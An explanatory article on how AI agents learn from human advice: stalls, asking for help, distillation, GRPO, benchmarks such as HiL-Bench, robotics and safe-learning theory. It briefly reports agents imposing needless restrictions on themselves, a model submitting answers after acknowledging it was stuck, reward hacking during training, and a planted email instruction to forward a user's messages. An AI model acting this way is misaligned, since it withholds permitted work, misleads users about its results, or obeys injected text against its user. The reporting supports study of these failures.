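# How AI systems learn from human advice when they get stuck

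## What it means for an AI system to get stuck, ask and learn

Learning from human advice means improving an AI system by having a person tell it something useful about a task instead of doing the task for it. *Reinforcement Learning With Human Advice* (Najar and Chetouani, 2021) counts instructions, hints, corrections and ratings as advice, but not demonstrations. Most of these systems today are agents built on large language models. The model writes text or code, a program runs it, the model reads the result, and this repeats until the task is done. Sometimes an agent stalls, meaning that it cannot make progress with what it knows and can do. A person, called the adviser, may then help, and developers may train the model so that it still benefits from the help after the adviser has gone.

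In one example, an agent has to name the authors' institutions for a paper called "2D-FRFT Encryption" in DBLP, a database of computer science publications. It writes a few lines of Python that look up the paper, copy each author's institution into a list and submit the list. Two authors are from the same university, so the list includes it twice and the answer is wrong. The people running the agent read its trace, see the mistake and write a hint: "Remember to remove duplicate institutions." With that hint at the end of its prompt, the same model collects the names in a Python set, which keeps only one copy of each.

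Training then uses two copies of the model, a teacher and a student. The teacher's input includes the hint, while the student's contains only the question and the work so far. Training adjusts the student's weights (the billions of numbers that determine its outputs) until it responds as the teacher does, at which point it has internalised the hint. The case comes from *Memento No More* (2025), in which Alakuijala, Gao and colleagues trained an agent through three rounds of such corrections.

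The agent in this case never asked for help. Its code ran without errors, but it gave a wrong answer. Najar and Chetouani relay an old account that divides taking advice into five steps: request or receive the advice, convert it into an internal representation, turn that into something usable, integrate it, and judge its value. Here people noticed the problem at the start and judged the value of the advice at the end.

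### Three kinds of stall

What a person can usefully say depends on what is missing. In an information stall, the missing piece is a fact or an intention that only a person has. Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026), in *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, built 300 programming and database tasks around gaps of this sort. One query has to count "quick pit stops", and nothing in the task defines quick. Of the 1,131 gaps, 42% are absent values like this one, 36% are ambiguous requests and 22% are contradictory instructions. The team kept a task only if reference models passed it at most 5% of the time without help, and if at least one model came near 90% once it had the missing answers. So these are not problems that a cleverer model could reason its way out of. (A language model stood in for the human and handed out stored answers.)

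The duplicate institutions are an example of a skill stall. The agent had everything it needed but failed to make the right move. A short hint can be enough here because the model can already do what the hint points to. A hint doesn't help when the missing ability lies outside the model, as when no available tool can do the job. *AgentAbstain* (2026), a benchmark on when agents should hold back, treats that case separately, and the correct behaviour there is to admit that the ability is missing and stop.

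In an authority stall, the agent has a workable next step but lacks the authority to take it. In *Designing for Doubt*, Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian (2026) describe this as a case where an action would create a binding commitment or high-impact change that the user has not clearly approved. The agent should pause, state the consequences and ask for approval of that particular action. They want written policy, rather than the model's reading of the request, to determine which actions count as high-impact. Authority stalls also include choices of taste. In *Trustworthy agents in practice* (2026), Anthropic distinguishes gaps that an agent can close by looking something up from questions of preference or intent that only the user can settle.

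Real stalls mix these kinds. In Anthropic's example, an expense system rejects a hotel bill for exceeding the nightly cap. The agent lacks information, because it doesn't know the cap, but it asks for permission to look on the company's shared drive, where it could probably find it. Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian give the example request "give Sarah a bonus", which doesn't specify which Sarah, how much or why. If the agent guesses these details, it makes decisions on the user's behalf, and so oversteps its authority because it lacked information.

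Agents also stop when nothing prevents them from continuing. *OptionWorld* (2026), a benchmark for long-term personal assistants, sorts 1,936 problem cases by cause. Missing or unassembled information accounts for 30.2% of them, and restrictions that the agent imposed on itself account for 18.9%. For example, an agent that is banned from making commitments may assume that it can't make enquiries either, and it then needs to be told that it can.

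Only some of this advice is worth training into a model's weights. A threshold for quick pit stops holds for one client and one query, and a model that internalised it would apply it to other people's questions. Similarly, approval of Tuesday's payment doesn't cover Wednesday's. The habit of stopping at an undefined term or before a payment does carry over. Hints about skill are the best ones to internalise, though even "remove duplicates" is bad advice if the next question is how many authors each institution supplied. Alakuijala and colleagues tied each lesson to its situation by inserting a hint only at the steps where the mistake occurred.

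### Prompt, memory and weights

The quickest way to give a model advice is to put it in the prompt, the text that the model reads before it responds, but the advice lasts only until the session ends. It also interferes with other advice in the prompt. In the coaching experiment, an untrained Llama model solved 96.9% of its test tasks when the prompt held only the hints for the kind of task at hand, and 88.4% when it held the hints for all six kinds.

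Advice lasts longer when a program writes it to a file or database, searches that store on later tasks, and pastes any matches into the prompt. The model still receives the advice as text, and its weights don't change. *Contextual Agentic Memory is a Memo, Not True Memory* (2026) criticizes systems such as Reflexion on this point, an agent method called "verbal reinforcement learning" even though nothing in the model changes. The criticism seems right as a matter of definition, but it isn't an objection to using notes, because people can read, correct and delete them.

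A single fact is hard to find or remove once it is in a model's weights. *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (2026) uses a user's birthday as an example of a fact that is hard to locate there. Changing a fact requires more training, which can also damage skills the model already had, an effect called catastrophic forgetting. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with persistent memory, cites a benchmark in which external memory did better than weight updates, while forgetting grew worse as the interaction went on. Advice in the weights, however, needs no search and takes up no room in the prompt. Developers often train only an adapter, a small set of additional weights, and Alakuijala and colleagues merged theirs into the model after each round.

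An AI system should probably store what it learns in notes before adding it to its weights. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026) proposes that an agent test its experience in external storage, add only repeatedly verified patterns to its weights, and extract knowledge as text for inspection when the weights fail on new evidence. This is a design for future systems and has not yet been tested.

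### Policies, probabilities and KL divergence

A language model produces text one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time. At each step it gives every token in its vocabulary a probability, and a program picks one. The rule that yields these probabilities is called the policy, written π(a | s), which means the probability of action a in situation s. For a language model, s is all the text so far and a is the next token. The probability of a longer passage is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so three tokens with probabilities 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5 have a combined probability of 0.36.

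Suppose, with invented numbers, that when the agent chooses how to collect the institutions, it picks a set with probability 0.2 and a plain list with probability 0.8. With the hint in the prompt, the same model picks a set with probability 0.9 and a list with probability 0.1. Internalising the hint means raising the model's probability of picking a set without the hint from 0.2 towards 0.9.

Training needs a number for the gap between the two, and the usual choice is the Kullback–Leibler or KL divergence. For distributions P and Q it is

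D(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) · ln( P(x) / Q(x) ),

with the sum running over all options x. Take P as the probabilities with the hint and Q as those without. Then D = 0.9 · ln(0.9/0.2) + 0.1 · ln(0.1/0.8), or about 1.15. If training brings the student to 0.8 for the set, D drops to about 0.04, and it reaches zero only when the two distributions agree exactly.

KL divergence is often called a distance, although it is not symmetric, and swapping P and Q changes the starting gap to 1.36. In training, forward KL puts the teacher first and penalises the student most when it assigns low probability to what the teacher would do, while reverse KL puts the student first and penalises it most when it assigns high probability to what the teacher would avoid. Alakuijala and colleagues minimised forward KL on actions that the teacher had produced. *The Role of Feedback Alignment in Self-Distillation* (2026) explains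 that on-policy distillation, in which the student generates its own attempts and the teacher scores them token by token, uses an objective closer to reverse KL. When teacher and student are the same model under two prompts, the copy that sees the advice is called a self-teacher, and the training is called self-distillation. The advice is called privileged information because the teacher has it during training but the model will not have it in use.

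A change in "internal behaviour" can mean a change in output probabilities, as above, or in activations, the numbers that each layer of the network computes while it processes a particular text. It can also mean a change in the weights, which stay fixed between training runs. A hint in the prompt changes the activations and outputs but not the weights. Training changes the weights, which in turn changes the activations and outputs.

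Researchers mostly measure outputs, such as the success rate without the hint or the KL divergence on the student's tokens. Models that match on these measures may still reach their answers in different ways. *Representational Inertia* (2026) inserts activations from an original model into its fine-tuned version and finds that this can reverse the behaviour that fine-tuning added, which suggests that much of the original computation remains. *IA2* (2025) reports that fine-tuning works better when it also trains the model's activations to match those it has with examples in its prompt.

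### Reward, advantage and GRPO

Reinforcement learning requires only a score, whereas matching a teacher requires a teacher that already does better. The model makes a complete attempt at a problem, called a rollout, and receives a numerical score, called the reward. In the simplest arrangement, a verifier assigns the reward. This is an automatic check, such as a unit test or a comparison with an answer key, that gives 1 for a correct result and 0 otherwise. Where no such check exists, developers may use a reward model, which they train on human judgements to score outputs in place of humans.

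A raw reward is hard to interpret alone, since a 1 on an easy problem means little. The advantage corrects for this: it is how much better an attempt did than the policy does on average. If a policy earns 0.25 on average on some problem, an attempt that earns 1 has an advantage of 0.75. Older methods train a second network, often as large as the first, to estimate that average. Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced, does without the second network. It samples a group of attempts at the same problem and compares them with one another:

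Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / standard deviation of the group's rewards.

If four attempts earn rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 0, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so the correct attempt gets an advantage of about +1.73 and each of the others about −0.58. The update raises the probability of the tokens in the correct attempt and lowers the probability of those in the other three.

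Clipping and a KL penalty keep the policy from changing too abruptly. With a clipping limit of 0.2, if a token in a successful attempt had probability 0.50, raising it above 0.60 earns no further credit in that update. The KL penalty discourages the model from drifting away from a reference copy.

A model can improve a lot this way without an adviser. In *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the Chinese company DeepSeek-AI trained a model with GRPO on 16 attempts per question, scoring reasoning problems by fixed rules for correctness and format. Without any human-written hints, the model's average accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

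But a reward of 0 doesn't show where an attempt went wrong. As *FIPO* (2026) points out, GRPO gives every token in an attempt the same advantage. In the institutions case, the lines that correctly looked up the paper would get the same advantage, −0.58, as the line that kept the duplicates. The hint identifies the faulty line. And when every attempt in a group fails, all the advantages are zero and the model learns nothing from the group, which is one reason researchers are using hints in reinforcement learning again.

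### Who can check whom

Much of the advice AI systems receive concerns questions that have no answer key, so a system may be unable to check whether the advice is right. The difficulty depends on why the system is stuck. If it needs a method, it can often test a hint by trying it. If it lacks a piece of information, it can't test the answer this way. Trinh and colleagues required that no agent be able to find or guess the missing information, so if a person says that "quick" means under 22 seconds when the right figure is 25, the agent can't detect the error from the task. If the system needs authorization, the problem is knowing who is giving it. Anthropic warns that emails can contain planted instructions, such as an order to forward the user's last ten messages, which a vulnerable model may obey as though its user had written them.

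The adviser may also be unable to check the system. Alakuijala and colleagues had correct answers for all their training tasks. They write that without such answers, developers could look for runs that never finish or errors in the code, or have people label failures by hand. Neither automatic check would have caught the list with duplicates, and people are not dependable at this kind of review. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that having an overseer does not make oversight reliable, that current agents give users almost no means of overseeing them, and that long use of automation erodes the skills oversight requires. It is a position paper that draws on research into automation and reports no new experiment.

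Using a reward model to judge answers still leaves the problem of making those judgements reliable. DeepSeek-AI did not use learned reward models for reasoning problems because, in large-scale training, models learned to get high scores without giving good answers, a failure known as reward hacking. It did use a reward model for general helpfulness, where it had no fixed rule for scoring answers, and the preference judgements came from an earlier model, DeepSeek-V3, instead of people. It used those rewards only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in the final stage of training because it had found that more steps could lead to reward hacking again.

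## When a system should ask for help

An agent that stalls can keep trying alone or ask its adviser, and asking uses up the adviser's time. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point and a wrong one earns 0. Let z be the system's own chance of being right, a the adviser's chance, and c the cost of asking, in the same points. Working alone earns z on average. Asking and then using the adviser's answer earns a − c, because the system pays the cost whether or not the answer is right. So it should ask when

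a − c > z.

Suppose a system's chance of success is z = 0.55 alone and a = 0.80 with advice, and success earns a reward of 1. If asking carries a penalty of 0.1, the system earns 0.70 on average by asking, so it should ask. If the penalty is 0.3, it earns only 0.50 by asking and does better alone. The break-even penalty is 0.25, the difference between the two chances.

This calculation counts only the current problem. Suppose, with invented numbers, that developers train the adviser's answer into the model, and that this raises its success rate by 0.02 on each of ten later problems worth 1 point each. The later gain is 10 × 0.02 = 0.20, so asking with a penalty of 0.3 is now worth 0.80 − 0.30 + 0.20 = 0.70, which is more than 0.55. The break-even penalty rises to 0.45. This leaves out the cost of training and the harm from learning a wrong answer, and nobody knows the 0.02 in advance. Still,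 it implies that a system that keeps what it learns should ask more often than one that doesn't, especially early on, when most of its problems are still ahead.

To apply the rule, a system needs a decent estimate of z. A system is calibrated if, for example, 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence are right. If its true chance is 0.55 but it estimates 0.75, it won't ask for help when asking deducts 0.1 points, and it loses an average of 0.15 points each time. A common way to improve calibration is temperature scaling, which divides the scores behind the model's probabilities by one constant, fitted on questions with known answers. This makes the confidence more realistic without changing the ranking of the answers. *Language models seek help despite guaranteed score losses in question answering* (You, Jia and colleagues, 2026) reports that this method reduced the average gap between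 confidence and accuracy to between 0.02 and 0.06 in seven models.

The adviser's average accuracy can also mislead, since someone who is right 80% of the time may be no use on this particular problem. *Strategic Decision Support for AI Agents* (Kiyani, Noorani and colleagues, 2026) therefore uses the value of support, which is the probability, given the problem and the agent's draft answer, that help would materially improve the result. The aim is to ask as rarely as possible while limiting how often the agent goes without help that would have made a difference. The paper proves that the best policy is to ask whenever the value of support exceeds a fixed threshold. An agent can find out whether help makes a difference only by asking, so the algorithm sometimes asks at random when the value is below the threshold and uses the results to adjust the threshold. In tests with Gemini 2.5 Flash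 on medical diagnosis, database queries, household planning and mathematics, the algorithm asked far less often than the model did when left to decide, and it missed useful help at a similar or lower rate.

Tasks with many steps need a further correction. Min, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Regulation and Requesting Interventions*, trained a model to estimate, at each step, the chance that an agent would finish a household task. A threshold on that estimate worked well for deciding when to abandon a task. It worked badly for deciding when to get help with a single step. Help raised the estimate, the agent took back control, the estimate fell, and the system called for help again. Their corrected rule asks when

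r < Δp / ΔM,

where r is the price of one request, Δp is the gain in the chance of success from asking now, and ΔM is the number of extra requests, now and later, that asking now leads to. With about one request per task, this did about as well as getting help at every step, which took about eight. (The helpers were stronger models and search procedures, not people.)

### Asking at a guaranteed loss

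You et al. tested whether models follow the basic rule when the prompt gives them the expert's accuracy and the penalties for asking. Each of the seven models saw 2,291 multiple-choice questions under 54 conditions, combining three levels of expert accuracy, three fixed penalties for asking and six penalties for waiting. The model could pick one of four answers or consult the expert. At the highest waiting penalty, 1.5 points, a correct answer from the expert earns at most −0.5, while a wrong answer given alone earns 0, so a model should never ask, however unsure it is. All seven models still asked under this penalty, at rates from 20.8% to 94.1%.

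The models also responded little to the expert's accuracy. When asking carried no penalty, raising the expert's stated accuracy from 60% to 95% should have raised the rate of asking by 42 to 72 percentage points, but the actual changes ranged from −4.3 to +5.6 points. Adding a small waiting penalty of 0.1 raised the rate by 12 to 14 points in four of the models. All seven did ask more when they were less confident. So they respond to their own confidence (z in the inequality) and largely ignore the expert's accuracy (a) and the penalty (c).

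In a separate task without any questions to answer, all seven models picked the larger of two numbers at least 98.5% of the time. But when they had to work out from the accuracies and the cost whether asking or answering would score higher, they were right only 58.5% to 69.0% of the time. Always choosing the same action would have been right 50% of the time. Giving them both expected scores raised their results to between 83.4% and 99.7%. However, including similar information in prompts with real questions made the models' own answers less accurate.

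These are fairly small models, the largest with 32 billion parameters, and You and colleagues ran them with reasoning switched off. They also chose models that asked for help sometimes, but not always, when it was free. A broader run on 46 models, among them GPT-6 Sol, gives a better idea of how common the problem is. At the highest cost, 28 of them asked on clearly more than 5% of questions and 16 on more than half. This may be because training has made "consult an expert" look like a good answer at any price, though the experiments don't test this.

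To see where the decision comes from, the team used activation patching, copying a model's activations on a question under one condition into its run on the same question under another. In 18 of 36 comparisons across three small models, copying in both directions significantly shifted the preference for asking as predicted. Adding a small cost made two of the models, Qwen3-4B and SmolLM3-3B, ask more, when it should have made them ask less. Replacing only the activations at the cost figure reproduced this effect, so the figure does affect their decisions.

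Fine-tuning reduced regret, the number of points lost by not taking the better action, by 59% to 87% on new questions, from at least 0.100 per question to at most 0.041. But the models also became less consistent. An expert who is right 80% of the time for free is worth the same as one who is right 90% of the time for 0.1 points, so a model should treat the two alike. A measure of how often the models' decisions differed between such equivalent offers rose from 0.05–0.10 before training to 0.11–0.31 after it. The models probably learned useful reactions to particular numbers more than they learned to subtract the points charged from the expert's accuracy.

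A simpler remedy is to take the decision away from the model. In a test with 2,000 trivia questions, eight models could answer alone or request an answer from the larger Qwen3-32B. You and colleagues kept both answers fixed and let a separate program choose between them by the basic rule. The program's choices scored 0.180 to 0.273 more points per question than the models' own. It did just as well using a single accuracy figure for each model as using a confidence estimate for each question. Developers can easily measure that accuracy figure, although one average will presumably work less well when questions vary more in difficulty.

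### Noticing that something is missing

In those experiments, the option to ask was always listed. A coding agent in the middle of a task must first notice that it lacks something, and HiL-Bench measures whether it does. Annotators took tasks from two older benchmarks, SWE-Bench Pro for software and BIRD for SQL database queries, and added three to five gaps, called blockers, to each task. The undefined "quick pit stops" is one example. Each blocker had to be realistic, essential to the task and independent of the others, with one correct answer. The agent gets the stored answer to a blocker only if its question targets that blocker. Otherwise, it gets the reply "irrelevant question".

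An agent discovers most blockers only after it starts work. When Trinh and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 the text of the SQL tasks but no access to the databases, its questions covered 11% of the blockers, compared with 61% when it had access. A system that asks all its questions at the start would therefore miss most blockers.

The benchmark's main score, Ask-F1, combines two quantities. Precision is the share of the agent's questions that target a blocker, and recall is the share of blockers that its questions resolve. Ask-F1 is their harmonic mean:

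Ask-F1 = 2 · precision · recall / (precision + recall).

The harmonic mean of precision and recall stays close to the lower of the two, so an agent can't score well by asking about everything. An agent that resolves four of five blockers with 50 questions has a recall of 80% and a precision of 8%, and scores 14.5%.

With full information, the models solved 75–89% of tasks in at least one of three attempts (pass@3). When they had to judge for themselves whether to ask, they solved 4–24%. The best result was on SQL tasks, where Claude Opus 4.6 solved 39.3%, compared with 90.7% with full information. No model solved more than 9.4% of software tasks. These scores understate how well the models ask, because a task counts as solved only if the agent resolves every blocker. An agent that finds each of four blockers with probability 0.6 finds all four only 13% of the time.

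The model families failed in different ways. GPT-5.3-Codex and GPT-5.4 resolved only 14–27% of blockers and mostly went ahead on wrong assumptions. Giving them a way to ask changed little, because they seldom detected that anything was missing. Claude Opus 4.6 detected gaps more often, but in 45% of the failures that the team classed as alignment failures, it acknowledged in its reasoning that it was stuck and submitted an answer anyway. Gemini 3.1 Pro asked broad questions on SQL tasks, and only 36% of them addressed a blocker, but it made good use of the replies. Being able to ask did not help it in the same way on software tasks.

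Trinh and colleagues then trained Qwen3 32B to ask better questions. Ask-F1 gives one score at the end of a task, which provides little guidance about individual questions, so they rewarded each question separately. A question that targets a blocker earns 0.3, and an irrelevant or repeated one loses 0.1. At the end, the agent also earns the share of blockers it has found. In a task with four blockers, an agent that asks five questions and hits three different blockers gets 0.9 − 0.2 + 0.75 = 1.45. This reward encourages asking. Even without the final bonus, a question raises the expected reward if it has more than a one in four chance of hitting a blocker, and the bonus lowers that threshold.

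After training on 120 tasks in one domain, the model had better precision, recall and pass@3 on 30 new ones. Pass@3 improved even though the reward never checked whether the final answer was right. Training on SQL tasks also made the model better at asking for help on software tasks, and vice versa, though these gains were smaller. Trinh and colleagues conclude that the model learned a general ability to detect uncertainty it can't resolve. It may have, or it may have just learned to look for a few blockers in every task. That habit would also transfer, because both domains use the same tool for asking and have three to five blockers per task. Tasks without blockers would be needed to tell the two explanations apart.

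How often an agent asks also depends on its harness, the software that gives the model its tools and standing instructions. *HiL-Dynamics* (Trinh, Luu et al., 2026) tested newer commercial harnesses on the same benchmark. With default settings, OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.5 reached a pass@3 of 7%, and Anthropic's Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.7 reached 3%. Telling the agent that it must ask, and would fail if it didn't, raised Codex's pass@3 to 53% and its average number of questions from 0.5 to 4.7, but raised Claude Code's pass@3 only to 12%. Claude Code responded more when it was no longer allowed to skip a question whenever it thought the code already contained the answer. Some harnesses also discouraged or blocked questions once the agent had moved from planning to writing code, so part of the failure was due to product design.

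Newer models do much better. On the leaderboard that Trinh and colleagues maintain, Muse Wonder 1.0 led in early December 2026 with 79.67, followed by Claude Fable 5.2 with 77.33, while Claude Opus 4.6 had 38.33. The leaderboard doesn't specify its metric, so these scores shouldn't be compared with the 24% above. Still, the early-2026 finding that leading models can't judge when to ask no longer holds for the best models, at least on this kind of task.

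### Asking in games and on robots

Physical and simulated agents often use a much cruder trigger. In *Requesting Expert Reasoning*, Wang, He and Lu (2026) built AHCE, a Minecraft agent that asks a human player for help once a sub-task has failed more than three times in a row. A sub-task fails when it runs past its time limit. The rule doesn't account for the player's skill or the burden of asking. The system learns how to talk to the player, but not when to ask. A language model asks questions, reads the replies, asks again if something is unclear, and writes a plan. Wang and colleagues trained this model with GRPO on general-knowledge questions that take several steps to answer, so it had no Minecraft training before it worked with players.

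Ten people with Minecraft experience each helped with 15 tasks. On the hard ones, such as making a stone pickaxe, the agent succeeded 10% of the time on its own. Among other things, it didn't know that players find stone by digging down. When players read the agent's log and gave advice, success rose to 68%, and with the trained dialogue model it reached 82%. Most of the gain came from having a person to ask. The dialogue model mainly made helping faster, cutting the time a player spent on a hard task from 310 seconds to 79.

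The limit of three was a compromise. For the stone pickaxe, raising it from one to three cut the share of the total time that involved the player from nearly 30% to 10%. Above three, success fell sharply because the agent got into situations it couldn't recover from.

He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *PACT*, train the decision itself. Their household robot works with a simulated person over several days and can ask what the person intends or what exactly they need. The reward depends on whether the robot asked and whether it needed to, with c as the cost of a question:

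| | Robot's own guess is right | Robot's own guess is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Robot acts without asking | 1 | −1 |
| Robot asks | −c | 1 − c |

The table gives a different threshold from the basic rule. If p is the robot's chance of being right alone, acting scores 2p − 1 on average and asking scores 1 − p − c, so on a single decision the robot should ask when p < (2 − c)/3. With c = 0.1, it should ask when p is below 0.63, whereas the basic rule would have it ask whenever p is below 0.9, because the simulated person always gives the right answer. The difference comes from the lower left cell, where a robot that could have managed alone gets no credit for helping correctly after it asks. This discourages unnecessary interruptions, but it also means that a robot which is 70% sure should guess even when c is 0.

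In simulations by He and colleagues, the policy trained on this reward achieved high accuracy with fewer questions than a model prompted with two examples, which asked the most. The policy often asked a lot at first and less as its history with the person grew, which is consistent with the earlier calculation about lasting advice. They did not test it with real users, who might answer wrongly or get annoyed.

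Jiang, Paris and colleagues (2026), in *Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help*, put people in charge of a real robot. Their system learns from 134 recorded missions in simulated tunnels. It learns when to ask for help, and it also learns to predict how much progress the robot will make alone and how much a human intervention will help. These predictions are close to the two sides of the basic rule. The system earns 1 point per time step for ordinary progress and more than 6 points for an alert that leads to human help and further progress. It loses 1 point for an alert followed by help that achieves nothing.

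Twenty people each supervised a Boston Dynamics Spot robot for three ten-minute sessions as it explored outdoors, and also checked the objects it detected. In one session the robot sent no alerts. In another it followed fixed rules, such as sending an alert if it had moved less than 4 centimetres in 12 seconds. In the third it used the learned policy.

| Average per session | No alerts | Fixed rules | Learned policy |
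|---|---|---|---|
| Area explored (m²) | 569 | 596 | 678 |
| Number of alerts | none | 17.0 | 10.7 |
| Share of alerts leading to help and progress | none | 47% | 63% |
| Workload score (lower is better) | 51.5 | 43.8 | 39.5 |

The learned policy led to more exploration, fewer interruptions and a lower reported workload. Participants' trust in the robot didn't differ significantly between the sessions. Most participants were novices, so it's unclear whether experienced operators would benefit as much. In simulation, though, the policy also helped when the advice came from a model of expert behaviour.

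### Asking a mentor when mistakes are permanent

All these systems learned partly by making mistakes. That approach is unsuitable for a surgical robot, or any other system whose mistakes can't be undone. Some learning theorists study whether an agent can learn safely in such settings if it can consult a mentor, and how often it has to.

Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, study an agent that receives a series of inputs and for each one either acts or asks what the mentor would do. The payoff μₜ in round t is the chance of getting through that round without a catastrophe. The chance of getting through all T rounds is the product of the payoffs, and the agent's regret is how far it falls short of the mentor:

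regret = Π μₜ(mentor's action) − Π μₜ(agent's action).

This standard is strict because the agent's chance of surviving every round is the product of its chances in each one. An agent that is 99.9% safe in each round has a 37% chance of surviving 1,000 rounds. In ordinary learning theory, it is enough for the average loss per round to shrink to zero, but here the total loss must shrink to zero.

Plaut and colleagues first show that, in general, an agent that asks in a shrinking share of rounds can do arbitrarily badly compared with the mentor, even when the mentor is perfectly safe. They then give an algorithm whose total regret and rate of asking both go to zero as T grows, under three assumptions. The first is that the mentor follows a fixed policy, which need not be the best one. The second, which the paper calls local generalisation, is that using the mentor's action from a similar situation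 x′ in situation x changes the payoff by at most L · ‖x − x′‖, for some constant L. The third is that the agent knows a class of policies that contains the mentor's and is simple enough to learn in the ordinary setting, where there are no catastrophes. The agent never observes the payoffs and learns only from the mentor's replies.

The guarantee only compares the agent with its mentor, so an agent with a reckless mentor ends up about as reckless. It also compares them on the same sequence of inputs, so it doesn't count the harm when an action leads to worse situations later. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) extends the approach to environments where actions permanently change what comes next and nobody resets the agent. There, regret and the number of questions both grow more slowly than the number of rounds. This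 guarantee is weaker because total regret can still grow.

An earlier approach, described in *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019), gives the agent a set of hypotheses about how the world works. The environment may contain traps, states in which the agent has permanently lost its chance of doing well. The agent picks a hypothesis at random according to its current beliefs and plans as if it were true, while a separate routine decides which actions to hand over to an adviser. Kosoy proves a regret bound without assuming that the environment can be reset or is free of traps. The proof covers only finite numbers of hypotheses, states and actions, and the designer must set the algorithm's parameters in advance for a particular time horizon.

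In *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, Cohen and Hutter (2020) drop the restriction to finitely many states. Their agent judges its plans by the worst of the world models it still finds plausible, and can defer to a mentor. They prove that the agent eventually does at least as well as the mentor. If it is pessimistic enough, then with probability as high as the designer likes, it also never causes an event of a given complexity that has never happened before. This includes disasters that nobody thought to define. The guarantee doesn't cover kinds of disaster that have already happened, and the idealised agent can be computed only with very simple sets of world models.

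For a practical system, the hardest part of this is recognising an unfamiliar situation. Agents trained to play the game CoinRun can fail to do so. The player runs from left to right past obstacles to collect a coin, which is normally at the far right of the level. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) confirmed an earlier finding that an agent trained on such levels learns to run to the end, and typically ignores the coin if it is somewhere else. The agent has learned the wrong goal, but nothing in its training could show this, because it always got the coin by reaching the end.

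Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, let such an agent ask a supervisor for help and compared several ways of deciding when. Asking improved performance under every method. But with the methods that relied on its internal state, the agent asked only after it had gone wrong. Further tests suggested that this internal state didn't represent the coin at all, so a coin in an unusual place gave the agent no reason to be uncertain. Better calibration wouldn't fix this, because the signal being calibrated lacked the necessary information. More varied training can fix it. In *Goal Misgeneralization*, agents trained with the coin anywhere in the last fifth of the level later collected it wherever it was.

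## Learning from instructions, corrections and ratings

An adviser may respond with a sentence, an action or the press of a button, and the system's designers have to decide what that signal means. A press of "good" could be a reward for the system to seek again, a label marking the action as right, or a comment that the action was better than usual. Each interpretation changes the system differently, and one of them can make a robot stop doing what its trainer has just praised.

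### Advice as statements and rules

The oldest proposal treats advice as facts to reason from. McCarthy (1960), in *Programs with Common Sense*, described the advice taker, a program that people could improve just by making statements to it, even if they knew little or nothing about how it worked. He contrasted it with Arthur Samuel's checkers program, which tuned the weight it gave to each feature of a position and avoided repeating play that had lost earlier games, but had no way to discover an abstract principle of the game. McCarthy argued that a program must be capable of being told something before it can learn it.

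Programmers usually give a machine orders. McCarthy wanted to give it mostly declarative sentences, which describe the situation, and only a few orders to say what the person wants. The program can combine a declarative sentence with whatever it already knows, so the adviser doesn't need to worry as much about the order of the sentences or the state of the program. In his example, a traveller at a desk at home wants to get to the airport. One stored rule is that the traveller can walk from one point to another within the same walkable place. The desk and the car are both at home, which is walkable, so the traveller can walk to the car. A similar rule covers driving to the airport, which is in the same drivable county as home. The program also has a rule to carry out the first step of any plan that leads to something it wants, so it concludes do(go(desk, car, walking)), an order to walk from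 the desk to the car. An adviser who wanted it to consider trains could add a rule about them without changing the rest.

McCarthy had not yet programmed any of this. The argument needs 16 premises, and a program that knows many other things must first find those 16. Applying the deduction routine to everything in memory would take too long, so McCarthy suggested filing general rules under the goals they serve, and left the details for later. The logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, who commented on the talk, said it belonged in a "Journal of Half-Baked Ideas". He was right that parts were missing, and finding the relevant advice is still a problem for agents that keep it in notes. McCarthy and Minsky, who date the talk to November 1958, were also working on the programming language that became Lisp, which they intended for the advice taker.

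In Soar, an architecture for problem-solving programs from the 1980s, an agent works towards a goal by applying operators, which are actions such as moving to a table. If it can't determine which operator to choose or how to carry one out, it reaches an impasse and creates a subgoal to resolve it. When the subgoal produces a result, a process called chunking writes a rule whose conditions are the facts the result depended on and whose conclusion is the result. The next time those facts hold, the rule fires and the impasse doesn't occur.

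Instructo-Soar, the agent Huffman and Laird describe in *Flexibly Instructable Agents* (1995), asks a person for instructions when it reaches an impasse. It controls a simulated robot in a room with tables, blocks and buttons. When the instructor says "Pick up the red block", the agent has no operator for picking things up. It creates one with a slot for the object and links it to the words "pick up", but reaches an impasse because it has no procedure for carrying it out. It asks for help, and the instructor tells it to move to the yellow table. The next instruction is to move the arm above the red block, but the arm must be raised first, so the agent asks again. The instructor says "Move up". The agent simulates raising the arm, finds that this would let it get above the block, and stores the general rule that to get above an object on the table where it is standing, it should raise the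 arm. The instructor then tells it to move down, close the hand and move up, and says that the operator is finished.

At this point the agent can only repeat the same task exactly, because it followed the instructions without knowing what "pick up" was meant to achieve and memorised them by rote. It now guesses the goal by listing everything that has changed since the request: the robot is at a table, it is holding the block, and the block and gripper are in the air. The instructor can remove anything irrelevant, such as being at the table.

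Once the agent has a goal, it replays the instructions in simulation and works out which facts each step depended on. The rule it learns from "Move to the yellow table" leaves out the color and includes conditions the instructor never stated: the object must be on that table and small enough to grip, and the gripper must be open. With such rules for every step, the agent can also pick up the green block, and it can adapt if another robot takes the block halfway through.

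This works only if the agent knows enough to explain the instructions to itself. In one test, Huffman and Laird removed its knowledge of side effects, such as the fact that closing the hand around a block means holding the block. The simulated replay then ended with nothing in the hand, so the agent had to guess the rule's conditions from simple heuristics. It learned a rule for picking up any block, when the rule should have covered any small object. The instructor could correct this rule, but only after noticing the mistake.

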